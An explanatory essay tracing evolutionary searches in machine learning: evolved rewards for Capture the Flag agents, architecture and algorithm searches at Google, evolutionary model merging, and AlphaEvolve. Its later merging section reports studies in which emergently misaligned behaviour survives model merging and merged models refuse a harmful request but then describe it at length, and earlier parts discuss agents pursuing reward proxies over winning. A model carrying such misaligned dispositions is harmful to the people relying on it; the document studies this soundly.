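
Early in training, the agents received a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. As they improved, this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled. The agents' play also changed during training. They began camping in the opponents' base early, often followed a teammate in the middle of training but rarely did so later, and defended their home base more towards the end.

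To find out how much the evolved rewards contributed, the researchers trained several reduced versions of the agent. Two of these differed only in the reward. One used the fixed points from Quake III Arena, such as six for capturing the flag and one for picking it up, and the other used evolved values. In a variant of the game without opponents, a team with the fixed points collected 14 flags per match and a team with evolved rewards collected 23. The full agent, which also had a network with a fast and a slow component, collected 37. It also had the highest skill rating in ordinary Capture the Flag, while the skill of an agent that trained against itself with the fixed points levelled off below that of the human players.

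### How far the rewards were from winning

The evolved reward differs from the fitness partly in what it counts. An agent that tags opponents all game collects points even if its team loses, so its reward can be high when its fitness is low.

The second is timing. The training program discounts future rewards by 1% per step, and the agents take 15 steps per second, so a reward loses half its value for every 4.6 seconds of delay. An agent therefore learns mainly from what happens in the next few seconds, though the result of the match may be minutes away. Hunger similarly makes an animal look for food now, though the effect on its reproduction comes much later.

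But the rewards could not drift far. People wrote the list of events, nearly all of which have an obvious connection to winning. People also chose which events were good and which were bad, and the outer loop could never reverse that choice, because changing a number by 20% never changes its sign. The outer loop could double the reward for tagging, but it could not give a positive reward for being tagged or reward anything that was not on the list.

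Jaderberg and colleagues tested the agents in several settings that they had not trained in:

- They used new maps, some of them larger than those in training, and teams of one to four players. The agents remained strong.
- In a tournament with 40 people who had experience of such games, a team of two people captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents.
- In the variant without opponents, the full agent collected 37 flags per match, compared with 44 for the same design trained only on that variant.
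- Two professional games testers practised against a fixed pair of agents. On one complicated map, they learned the agents' preferred routes and won consistently after six hours. On random maps, they still won only 25% of games after twelve hours.

The agents beat people partly because they reacted faster and tagged more accurately, but they still won more often than people did when the researchers reduced their accuracy to a human level. DeepMind (2019) later reported that agents trained with human-like reaction times also performed well.

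None of these tests separates the evolved reward from winning. The agents' loss to the professional testers looks like a gap in skill, since the testers avoided the agents' usual routes. The variant without opponents removes tagging, but a team still does well by collecting flags, which the agents' rewards also favoured. A test like the one with the blue doors would make the agents choose between points and victory, for example by placing an easily tagged opponent far from both flags, so that chasing it earns points but loses the game. Jaderberg and colleagues did not report such a test, so it is unclear whether the agents would have kept trying to win.

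### Evolving rewards for cooperation

Another DeepMind group used the same training system to study selfishness. In Capture the Flag, a good reward helps the agent that has it, but a reward for helping others may harm that agent. Wang, Hughes and colleagues tested whether an outer loop could still evolve a reward of this second kind in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019).

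The experiments used two simple games in which groups of five agents collect apples. In Cleanup, apples stop growing if waste builds up in the water supply. An agent has to leave the apple field to remove the waste, and it earns nothing for doing so. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so an agent that strips a patch gains at first but leaves less for everyone. In both games, each agent does best in the short run by leaving the cleaning or restraint to others.

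Each agent's reward was the apples it collected, minus penalties from tagging, plus an extra amount from a very small neural network. The network's inputs were the five players' recent rewards, and its 14 adjustable numbers evolved. Mutation could raise or lower each number by 0.1, so the outer loop could change a value's sign, which it could not do in Capture the Flag. Evolution could therefore determine whether another agent's success increased or decreased an agent's own reward.

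At first, each agent had its own reward network, and the outer loop copied agents according to their own scores. Without any reward network, the agents had scored a total of 0 in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest. Adding separate reward networks didn't help in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. Selection works against a reward that makes an agent clean the water, because that agent loses apples to the others and is less likely to be copied.

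The researchers found two ways around this. One was to group the most cooperative agents together so that they benefited from each other's help. This worked well but needs a reliable signal of who cooperates, which is often unavailable. The other was to evolve the agents' policies and reward networks as two separate populations. The program copied the 50 policies, the networks that choose actions, according to their own scores. All five players in a game shared one reward network, whose fitness was the group's total score. This worked about as well as grouping cooperators or using a reward that researchers had designed by hand in earlier work.

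The evolved rewards differed between the two games. In Cleanup, a simple rule that rewarded agents when others received rewards seems to have been enough. In Harvest, the two final weights became large with opposite signs, which the researchers interpret as a more complicated rule that discourages taking too many apples.

The gap between a policy's fitness and its reward is wider here than in Capture the Flag. The program copied policies based only on their own scores, but each policy learned partly from other agents' success. This resembles a person who cares about strangers at some cost to their own reproduction. The shared reward network, however, was selected on the group's total score, and the reward it produced matched that fitness quite well. The researchers deliberately selected the two parts on different scores.

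The search was also small. The outer loop could change an agent only after four million steps, and the researchers examined the evolved weights after 150 million steps, which allows at most 37 rounds if both figures count the same kind of step. The researchers evaluated the agents only in the games the agents had trained in. The difference between the two evolved rewards suggests that agents with the Cleanup reward might do badly in Harvest, but the researchers did not report testing this. The agents also had exact information about each other's rewards, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

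### Use and theory since 2025

Researchers still develop population-based training. Variants from 2025 include *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* and *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*. The second found that the hyperparameter schedules a population discovers can also train a single new network from scratch. The population is therefore needed only once, and its schedule can be reused as a compact set of instructions, a little like a genome. In reinforcement learning, where training is less stable, copying the weights may be an important part of the benefit, and the paper suggests that the method may be better treated there as a way of training weights.

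Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) write in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* that population-based training has seen little use in the post-training of language models, the stage that follows pre-training. They applied it to reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as puzzles and mathematics problems. They trained eight copies of a model with four billion weights (nine billion for one of the four sets of tasks), using four graphics processors per copy. Most experiments lasted 66 hours per copy, or about 2,100 processor-hours for the population.

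Xu and colleagues had to adapt the method because their measurements were noisy. Their validation set for the puzzles had 229 problems, so if a model solves half of them, chance alone typically moves its score by about three percentage points. A copying rule that reacted to small differences would often copy the luckier model, so their program copies a better model only when the weaker one is in the bottom quarter and far behind the leader. If the weaker model is only moderately behind, it keeps its weights and the program changes its hyperparameters. A copy also mixes the hyperparameters of the two models, which brings back some of the benefit of having two parents.

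On all four sets of tasks, the population had a higher average score than eight independent runs with the same computation. When the researchers deliberately started with poor settings on the puzzles, the population kept improving, while the independent runs lost their early gains. Comparing averages probably favours the population somewhat, because copying replaces failed runs, whereas someone with eight independent runs would keep only the best. The outer loop varies how the models train, including the formula for their updates and the choice of tasks, but not the reward, which comes from the programs that check the answers.

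In *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026) describe population-based training with equations like those biologists use for selection and mutation. In their model, the probability of copying network i is proportional to e^F, where F is its fitness, so a network with a fitness one point higher is about 2.7 times as likely to be copied. They let the population grow without limit and assume that the weights settle much faster than the hyperparameters change. Each hyperparameter setting then has an effective fitness, which is the average fitness of the networks produced by training with that setting. They prove that if one setting is best and selection is strong enough, the population's average setting moves towards it at an exponential rate.

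In this model, the learners' loss and the fitness are separate functions that need not resemble each other. If the hyperparameter were a reward value, selection would favour whichever value produced the fittest networks, whatever those networks had learned to pursue. Borghi and colleagues tested the theory on two simple mathematical functions and on balancing a pole on a moving cart. The limit they study is far from practice, where populations have between 8 and 80 members and the program copies networks that are still training.

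## Evolving network architectures at Google

Every network in a population-based training run has the same architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that data passes through, because copied weights only fit a network of the same shape. Someone has to design that architecture beforehand. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers at Google Brain published searches that evolved the architecture as well, and eventually the learning procedure. These searches tested thousands of designs, and in one case probably trillions.

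### From one layer to an image classifier

Real, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, evolved networks that sort photographs into ten classes. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square. They held back 5,000 of the training images and used each network's accuracy on those as its fitness. They did not use the test images for training or selection.

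Good image networks of the time relied on convolutions, layers that slide small filters across an image to detect patterns such as edges. The population started as 1,000 identical networks with a single layer and no convolutions, all of them very poor classifiers. Then 250 computers, the workers, independently repeated the same cycle:

1. The worker picks two networks at random and compares their fitness.
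2. It deletes the worse one and copies the better one.
3. It makes one random change, or mutation, to the copy.
4. It trains the copy for 25,600 steps of gradient descent (about 28 passes through the training images), measures its fitness and adds it to the population.

Eight of the eleven types of mutation changed the architecture. They could add or remove a convolution, change its filter size, its number of output channels or how far its filters move at each step, insert a connection that passes data on unchanged, or add or remove a connection that skips over layers. The other three changed the learning rate, reset the weights to random values, or left the network unchanged and gave it more training.

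The researchers deliberately kept the mutations small. Real (2018) explains in *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures* that turning a starting network into a known good design with a single mutation would have hard-coded the answer. He also acknowledges that the networks' parts, such as convolutions, already contained much expert knowledge.

A large network needs far more than 25,600 steps to train fully, so a copy kept its parent's weights in every layer whose shape the mutation had not changed. Training thus accumulated down a line of descent, and the best network was ready to use at the end of a run.

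Over five runs, the best networks averaged 94.1% on the test images, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The one with the highest fitness scored 94.6%. Each run took about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations on average. Both accuracies beat that of ResNet, a well-known human design from 2016, which scored 93.4%. But the search did not find a version of Wide ResNet, a wider design, that scored 96.0%, although the eleven mutations could in principle have produced it.

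Real and colleagues report that a run took a few days and that training one network took between a few seconds and a few hours, but not how many networks a run trained or how long the lines of descent were. If a run lasted four days and the average network took an hour, the 250 workers would have trained 24,000 networks. That would replace the population 24 times, so a typical survivor's line of descent would have included two dozen or more mutations. The actual numbers could easily be several times higher or lower.

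### What selection and inherited weights contributed

Two control runs used the same hardware for the same length of time. In one, the workers deleted and copied networks at random instead of comparing them. In the other, selection worked as usual but every copy started from random weights.

| Run | Test accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, average of five runs | 94.1% | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
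| No inherited weights | 92.2% | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| No selection | 87.3% | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

Selection made a large difference, but the comparison is not quite even because the run without selection did about 450 times less computation. Random changes mostly produced small, inadequate networks that trained quickly, and most of the run's time went on setting networks up. The run without inherited weights is a cleaner test, although it was done only once.

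Inheriting weights also meant that a network with a poor architecture could gain fitness because its ancestors had happened to draw the "do nothing" mutation several times and so had trained for longer. To test this, Real and colleagues reset all the weights in populations that had stopped improving. Accuracy dropped while the networks retrained, then rose above its old level. Selection had partly been favouring accumulated training over good architectures.

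Populations often stopped improving at a local optimum, a design that any single mutation makes worse even though several mutations together might improve it. Larger populations reached higher accuracy, which the researchers explain with the extreme case of a population of two. Once a network at a local optimum wins, each mutated copy of it is worse and loses the next comparison, so no copy survives long enough to receive a second mutation. In a larger population, a slightly worse network can go a while without being compared with the best ones and leave descendants in that time.

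Larger populations may have done better partly because they had more evaluations. The number of workers was always a quarter of the population, and every population ran for the same time. A higher mutation rate also helped populations that were stuck. Eight of ten escaped when the program made five changes to each copy instead of one, but the researchers did not recommend this because it took too long.

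They also tried three ways of combining two parents, such as mixing their trained weights or placing their architectures side by side. None improved the results, possibly because the effects of a neural network's parts do not simply add up, unlike those of the switches in MacKay's model.

### AmoebaNet

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) gave the outer loop much less freedom. It used a template from earlier work at Google in which a network is a stack of small modules, or cells. Normal cells keep the image at the same size, and reduction cells shrink it. All cells of the same kind share a design, so two designs describe the whole network.

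Each cell takes the outputs of the two previous cells as its inputs and combines them in five steps. Each step picks any two of the cell's inputs and earlier sums, applies one of eight operations to each, and adds the results. The operations include several kinds of convolution, two ways of summarising neighbouring pixels, and passing the data on unchanged.

The search began with 100 random designs. In each cycle, the program sampled 25 networks from the population and copied the design of the most accurate one. It usually made one change to the copy, either connecting a combination to a different input or replacing one operation. It then trained the new network from scratch, added it to the population and removed the oldest member, regardless of its accuracy. Each run trained 20,000 networks on 450 graphics processors in about seven days, or nearly four processor-hours per network.

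The 20,000 networks replaced the population of 100 about 200 times. But the processors trained 450 networks at once, and a network could not become a parent until its own training had finished. A generation typically took nearly four hours, so seven days allowed only about 44 generations, or somewhat more in lineages of networks that trained quickly.

Real and colleagues conjecture that removing the oldest network helps the search cope with noise in training. The same design trained twice will reach slightly different accuracies, so some networks score well by luck. Under the 2017 rule, a lucky network could stay in the population for a long time and leave many copies. When every network is soon removed because of its age, a design can survive only through offspring that do well when they are trained again. In small-scale experiments, removing the oldest network gave significantly better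 results than removing the worst in four of five settings. It also did better on a toy problem whose only difficulty was noise.

In five runs of each method, evolution and reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy, and both beat random search. Evolution improved faster early on and produced networks that needed less computation. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the lower computation arose because networks that train quickly join the population sooner, so they may become parents sooner and leave more descendants. Reproduction may therefore have depended on speed as well as accuracy, even though the score counted only accuracy.

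The most accurate design, AmoebaNet-A, set a record of 83.9% on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, after the researchers enlarged it to 469 million weights. It was the first evolved network to beat human designs on that benchmark. At a similar size, AmoebaNet-A scored 82.8% and NASNet-A, which reinforcement learning had found using the same template, scored 82.7%. Much of their quality probably came from the template.

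The researchers also looked at which mutations were still helping late in another run and applied more of the same kind by hand to make AmoebaNet-D. AmoebaNet-D won a competition for the cheapest network to train to a set accuracy on ImageNet, at $49.30.

### A genome of 98 bits

The simple AmoebaNet template makes it possible to calculate how much information its genome can hold. Choosing one of eight operations takes three bits. Each of the two cells has five combinations with two operations each, so the 20 choices of operation take 60 bits.

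The choice of inputs adds fewer bits. The first combination in a cell can take each of its two inputs from two available results, the second from three, and so on up to six for the fifth. One cell therefore has (2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6)², or 518,400, possible sets of connections. That is about 19 bits per cell and 38 for both.

The total is 98 bits, which allows about 3 × 10²⁹ descriptions. Some of them describe the same network, because swapping the two halves of a combination doesn't change the network. Counting each such pair once reduces the total to just under 90 bits. Ninety-eight bits can store about twelve characters of ordinary text, and the human genome's capacity is some 60 million times larger. The search trained only 20,000 of the possible networks. That was enough because the template makes good designs common, which is also why random search did fairly well.

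The researchers supplied everything else:

- the template and the list of eight operations
- the number of cells and the number of filters in them
- the training method, including the learning rate
- the images, their labels and the formula for the error that training reduces

None of the 98 bits specifies a training objective, and every network trained to predict the same labels. A network's architecture may have made some patterns easier to learn than others, so the outer loop could influence what the network learned from the images. But it could not give networks different objectives, even with more networks or more generations. The Capture the Flag search was far smaller but could give its agents different objectives, because they inherited their reward values.

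### Evolving the learning algorithm

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) used the outer loop to evolve the learning procedure itself. Each candidate was a short program with one part that set the starting values, one that made predictions, and one that updated the program's memory after it received the correct answer. The instructions came from a list of 65 mathematical operations, roughly what a student learns before calculus. Gradient descent was not on the list, so it had to evolve too. The main search began with empty programs and scored candidates on how accurately they told two kinds of small image apart.

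The main experiment ran for five days on 10,000 processor cores. Each core had its own population of 100 programs, a million in total, and the cores occasionally exchanged programs. Real and colleagues report a speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second per core but no total. If the cores kept up that speed throughout, they evaluated between 9 × 10¹² and 4 × 10¹³ programs, so 10¹³ is a reasonable round figure.

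The number of full evaluations was probably lower, because the program reused earlier scores for many duplicate candidates and stopped testing poor ones early. Smaller runs provide a rough check. In those, a core took about 12 hours to perform 100 billion training steps of one example each. At that rate, the main experiment would have performed about 10¹⁶ steps. A complete test took between 800 and 80,000 steps, depending on the task, so this would have been enough for between 10¹¹ and 10¹³ complete tests.

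The search went through 10¹³ candidates, about 500 million times as many as the AmoebaNet search and more than the largest possible number of lives in the human lineage since its split from chimpanzees. But each candidate took a fraction of a millisecond on average, while an AmoebaNet network trained for hours and a human life lasts decades.

The search rediscovered a two-layer neural network and the method for training it. The best program from the main experiment was 84.1% accurate on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 82.2% for a two-layer network designed by hand. The researchers tuned the hand-designed network with as much computation as they had used to evolve and tune the program. A random search would have had little chance, since accurate programs can be as rare as one in 10¹². In *AutoML-Zero*, a shorter account for Google's research blog, Real and Liang (2020) call the work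 preliminary and say that it has not yet produced fundamentally new algorithms.

Some of the evolved programs calculated their learning rate from other numbers in memory, such as the length of a vector, instead of storing a fixed one. That length happened to be a good learning rate on the small tasks in the search but not on larger images, where accuracy could fall dramatically until the researchers found the line and replaced it with a constant. The failure resembles the human taste for sweetness, because selection had favoured a substitute that worked only under the conditions in which it was selected. It was a failure of competence, since the update rule was still directed at reducing prediction errors but took steps of the wrong size.

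### Cheaper ways to search

Google also tried architecture evolution on the Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* (2019) describes a search that used translation as its test task and found a variant, the Evolved Transformer, with promising improvements over the original.

Meanwhile, according to Real and colleagues, better search spaces cut the hardware needed for comparable architecture search experiments from hundreds of graphics processors to one in only two years. Their one-processor example is DARTS, a method by Liu, Simonyan and Yang that blends all the candidate operations in a single network and uses gradient descent to learn how much of each to keep. This moves much of the search from the outer loop to the inner one. DARTS has no population, and a single training run replaces thousands of evaluations.

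An engineer who wants a good architecture therefore has reason to keep the outer loop small, especially when the candidates are large and take more compute to train. The AmoebaNet search trained 20,000 small networks, and nobody could afford to train a large language model 20,000 times. Evolutionary searches can still use small models in place of large ones, as AmoebaNet's did, and some recent searches need fewer evaluations because a language model proposes the changes instead of making them at random. Searches can also skip training altogether by evolving combinations of existing trained models.

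## Evolutionary model merging

Model merging makes a new network out of the trained weights of existing ones, without further training. In the simplest version, each weight of the new network is the average of the corresponding weights of its parents. Many people merge models by hand, trying different proportions until the result works well. In evolutionary merging, the outer loop is an evolutionary search that chooses the proportions. Candidates need no inner loop of training, so each one takes only as much computation as the test that scores it.

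### Combining trained weights

The parents normally have to come from the same base model. Song and Zheng (2026) explain why in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. In two networks that start from different random weights, units in the same position therefore do unrelated things, and averaging the networks usually gives a useless result. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on new data, changes the weights only a little and doesn't reorder the units. Song and Zheng also give a bound on the damage from averaging two models, which grows with the square of the distance between their weights.

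Most merging methods combine the changes that fine-tuning made to a base model's weights. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in a version fine-tuned for maths and 0.48 in a version fine-tuned for Japanese. The changes are +0.06 and −0.02, and adding both to the base gives 0.54, which undoes part of what the maths model learned. To reduce this interference, DARE sets a random share of each model's changes to zero, and TIES discards changes that go against the dominant direction, such as the −0.02 in this example.

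Another way to merge models is to splice layers from each into one longer network without changing the weights. Text then passes through most of the first model's layers and some of the second's. When people do this by hand, the resulting model usually produces nonsense.

### How CMA-ES searches

Most evolutionary merging uses CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a general method for finding good values for a list of numbers when there is no gradient to follow. For merging, the list might hold each parent's share of the mixture. The search goes as follows:

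1. Choose a starting point, such as 0.5 for every number, and a typical distance to search around it.
2. Draw a handful of candidates at random from a bell-shaped distribution centred on that point, so that most fall close to it and a few fall further away.
3. Build the merged model for each candidate, measure its fitness and rank the candidates.
4. Move the centre to a weighted average of the better half, with the best candidates counting most.
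5. Reshape the distribution. If good candidates tended to combine a high first number with a low second one, stretch it in that direction. If the centre keeps moving the same way, search further out, and if it moves back and forth, search closer in.
6. Draw new candidates from the new distribution and repeat.

### Sakana AI's experiment

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, combined the two ideas. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese. They took one Japanese model and two English maths models, each with seven billion weights and fine-tuned from the same base, Mistral 7B.

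The weight-merging search evolved six numbers, two for each of the three parent models, which set the share of that parent's changes to keep and how strongly to apply them. The researchers set the population size by a standard rule, 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋ for n numbers, which gives nine candidates per generation, and ran 1,000 trials, or about 111 generations. Fitness was accuracy on 1,069 school maths problems that the researchers had translated into Japanese, so the search needed about a million answers. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

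The layer-splicing search lined up three copies of the 64 layers of two models and evolved 192 switches that determined which layers to include. The switches allow about 6 × 10⁵⁷ combinations. The search also evolved up to 4,096 scaling factors for data passing from one layer to another. It ran for 100 generations of 128 candidates each, or 12,800 evaluations.

The final test used 250 other problems. The table also gives an average over nine general tests of Japanese.

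| Model | Japanese maths | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6% | 66.1 |
| First maths parent (WizardMath) | 18.4% | 60.1 |
| Second maths parent (Abel) | 30.0% | 56.5 |
| Weight merge with standard settings | 35.2% | 66.3 |
| Best parent after fine-tuning on the 1,069 problems | 43.2% | 55.9 |
| Evolved layer splicing | 36.4% | 53.2 |
| Evolved weight merge | 52.0% | 70.5 |
| Both evolved methods | 55.2% | 66.2 |

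To combine the methods, the researchers spliced layers of the Japanese parent into the evolved weight merge. This raised the score from 52.0% to 55.2%, a gain of only eight problems, which could be chance. The gain over the standard settings is much larger, so evolving six numbers helped a lot. The evolved strengths of the three parents were similar and added up to almost two, so the best merge amplified the parents' changes instead of averaging them.

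### What the search added

The parents could already do most of what the merged model did. WizardMath solves 83.2% of the English version of such problems, so its low score in Japanese was largely due to language. In one splicing experiment with larger models, the researchers examined the problems that only the merged model solved. The maths parent had sometimes reasoned correctly but in English, and sometimes misunderstood the Japanese question.

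CMA-ES uses fitness scores only to rank the candidates in each generation, which limits how much information the search can add to the merged model. Nine candidates can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so each generation adds at most 18.5 bits, and 111 generations add at most about 2,000. The merged model's weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, or 112 billion bits. Gradient training of the parent models produced nearly all of that content.

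The search also took far less computation than training. Akiba and colleagues report that an early stage of the Japanese parent's training used 100 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and estimate that this stage took more than 10,000 processor-hours. If each of the million answers in the search took 500 tokens, including the question, the search processed about half a billion tokens, 200 times fewer. Each token also took less computation because the search calculated no gradients.

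Sakana's search discarded each merged model after one test and never used it as a parent, unlike the networks in population-based training. To make the next generation, the search drew new merge settings from the adjusted distribution and merged the original parent models again.

### Merged models that persist

Some searches let merged models reproduce. *Knowledge Fusion By Evolving Weights of Language Models* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with a population of fine-tuned models. To make a child, the program takes one model and changes some of its weights by adding a scaled difference between the weights of two others. The child replaces its parent if it scores better.

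*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes M2N2, a later Sakana method that keeps an archive of 15 to 20 models. The program picks two, chooses a random point in the list of weights, and mixes the parents in one proportion before that point and in the reverse proportion after it. The child joins the archive if it beats the worst member, and it can then become a parent. After several rounds, a model may have many points where the mixing proportion changes.

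Two rules keep the archive varied. Each test problem offers a fixed amount of fitness, shared among the models that solve it, so a model gains more by solving problems that few others can. The second parent is usually a model that does well on problems where the first does badly. Abrantes and colleagues needed these rules because a plain genetic algorithm, which favours high scorers, soon filled its archive with near-identical models.

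The language-model experiment merged a model specialised in maths with one specialised in online shopping tasks. Each method had 1,000 evaluations, which took four high-end graphics processors about a day.

| Model | Maths | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths parent | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Shopping parent | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| CMA-ES, 32 mixing numbers | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Plain genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
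| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |

The M2N2 model has the best average score but lost almost half of the maths parent's score. Its lead over the plain genetic algorithm is modest but consistent across three runs.

In M2N2, unlike in population-based training, each child has two parents, so improvements from separate lines can combine. The researchers left out mutation because random changes do not work well on large models. All the variation came from the two original parents, so such a search eventually has nothing left to recombine. The fox breeders similarly relied on versions of genes that the founding foxes already carried.

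Merging also has a limit like the boundary between species, because models that have become too different no longer produce working offspring. Abrantes and colleagues suspect that models which evolve together would stay compatible, since an incompatible one would leave no descendants, but they have not tested this.

*EvoGM* (2026) combines both approaches. It searches over mixing proportions for several rounds, using the best merged models from each round as parents for the next. It also trains a generator to propose promising proportions so that it can make better use of a small number of evaluations.

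### Has the scale grown?

The number of evaluations has not grown by orders of magnitude since 2024. Sakana's layer-splicing search is still the largest of those below.

| Search | Models merged | Numbers evolved | Candidates at a time | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akiba and colleagues, weights (2024) | 3, of 7 billion weights | 6 | 9 | 1,000 |
| Akiba and colleagues, layers (2024) | 2, of 7 billion | 192 switches, up to 4,096 scaling factors | 128 | 12,800 |
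| Khalifa and colleagues (2024) | 16, of 104 billion | 16 | about 12 | 50 |
| M2N2 (2025) | 2, of 7 billion | 2 per merge | archive of 15 | 1,000 |
| Hyper-ES (2026) | 10 short training runs on a model of 0.5 billion | 960 | about 24 | about 1,200 |

The models and the pools of parents have grown more than the searches. In *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (2024), Khalifa, Tan and colleagues merged 16 models left over from the development of a commercial language model at the AI company Cohere. They tested 50 candidate merges, equivalent to about four generations. This search still took about 10% of the computation needed to train one such model, and the result beat the best simple averages by up to two points. The best merge for a mixture of coding and reasoning gave an above-average share to a model that answered every question with computer code and scored zero on a reasoning test.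 *Black-box Model Merging for Language-Model-as-a-Service with Massive Model Repositories* (2025) draws on more than 100 fine-tuned models but uses CMA-ES with a population of only 20.

Evaluation takes most of the compute. *Model Merging* (2026) points out that the search must run a large language model on a whole set of test questions for every candidate, which makes the method impractical for most people who merge models on a single processor. Much of the recent work is therefore on reducing the number of evaluations or the compute each one needs.

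*HYPER-ES* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that larger budgets would also not help much if the search had to change the weights directly. A model with half a billion weights can change in half a billion independent directions, and a random change is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to any useful one. Testing a few dozen candidates per generation barely improves the odds. The useless changes also accumulate, so the model drifts from its starting point.

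Hyper-ES gets its search directions from gradient descent. It trains a small language model on ten different sets of maths problems, for only seven steps each, and records how the weights change. CMA-ES then evolves 960 numbers that determine how to combine the ten changes in each part of the network. The running-time estimates assume 50 generations, after a coarse search for a good starting point.

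Hyper-ES averaged 57.1% on four maths tests, compared with 56.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning on slightly more data. Over three repeated runs, the gap narrowed to 0.6 points, about the size of the variation between runs. In a more informative comparison, Gu and colleagues replaced the ten trained changes with random ones, and the average fell to 47.6%, close to that of the untrained model. The outer loop could combine useful changes but not find them. Other researchers dispute how general this is. Gu and colleagues cite work from 2025 that evolved all the weights of a language model and reported results as good as reinforcement learning.

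### Do merged models inherit their parents' goals?

In all of these searches, fitness is a test score. The search cannot select directly for or against traits the test does not measure, so an unmeasured disposition in a parent's weights can spread along with a useful skill. Biologists call the equivalent in genomes hitchhiking, when a variant becomes common because it lies next to a beneficial one. Abrantes and colleagues saw a harmless case when they merged image generators and selected only for good responses to Japanese prompts. The final model also understood English, which several of its parents had learned.

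*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) is the most direct test of how merging affects a harmful disposition. It uses emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data also begins to behave badly on unrelated questions. The experimenters merged pairs of such models that had learned different narrow behaviours but shared the broad misbehaviour. The merged models kept 83 to 96% of the broad misbehaviour at every mixing proportion, in both model families tested.

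Merging dilutes a trait like this when only one parent has it. Averaging shrinks all of that parent's changes by the same factor, but the narrow and broad behaviours faded at different rates. An engineer therefore can't use the mixing proportion, or the amount of narrow behaviour that remains, to infer how much of the broad behaviour is left.

Merging can also weaken traits that developers want to keep. *AlignMerge* (2025) reports that plain merges of a model trained for safety and one trained for usefulness sometimes refused a harmful request and then described at length what people typically do in such situations. The paper proposes a competing method and describes these failures as a small set, so they may not be typical. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) merged between three and twelve models, each trained for helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. As more models were merged, errors from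 their preference data accumulated.

These results concern goals and habits that the parent models already had. Merged models inherit them directly through their weights, whereas human genes build a reward system from which each person learns what to want. The searches also do no training after the merge, so they have no inner loop in which a new goal could form, though selection could still make an existing goal more common. A good test would start an M2N2-style search with one misaligned parent that is also the best at the selected task, and measure the misalignment after each round of merging.

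## Program search by language models and the research cycle of AI companies

Merging recombines what trained models already contain, and most other evolutionary searches depend on random changes for anything new. In a newer family of searches, a language model writes the changes instead. The candidates are usually computer programs, and an automatic test determines which survive.

### AlphaEvolve

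The best known of these systems is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats this cycle:

1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, plus a few other good ones as inspiration.
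2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, along with instructions and any background the user has added.
3. A language model writes a change to the parent. A fast model produces most of the ideas, and a stronger, slower one contributes occasionally.
4. Evaluators run the new program, first on easy tests and then on harder ones, so bad candidates fail cheaply.
5. Promising programs go into the database with their scores.

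The database keeps programs of different kinds, such as short and long ones, for the same reason that M2N2's rules protect variety in its archive.

DeepMind's earlier system, FunSearch, needed millions of samples from a language model to evolve a single function of up to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and can evolve hundreds of lines. Because it tests so few candidates, it can use around 100 compute-hours on each one. At that rate, testing 5,000 candidates would take 500,000 compute-hours, or 57 years on one machine.

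AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method took 49 and had stood for 56 years. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for such methods by gradient descent, rather than evolving the method directly. The outer loop therefore had an inner loop, although the inner loop adjusts a table of numbers and not an agent. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Google also used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of the language model it runs on.

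Open-source systems soon copied AlphaEvolve's design. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system equals or beats AlphaEvolve on five of nine benchmarks. The comparison uses AlphaEvolve's published scores, so the two systems may have used very different amounts of computation. AlphaEvolve was still in use in 2026. For example, *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to encryption code for Google's own chips.

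### How written changes differ from mutations

AutoML-Zero changed its programs at random and tried about 10¹³ candidates. Biological mutations are also random, in the sense that they happen whether or not they would help. A language model can succeed with thousands of candidates because it reads a description of the goal and the scores of earlier attempts before it proposes a change.

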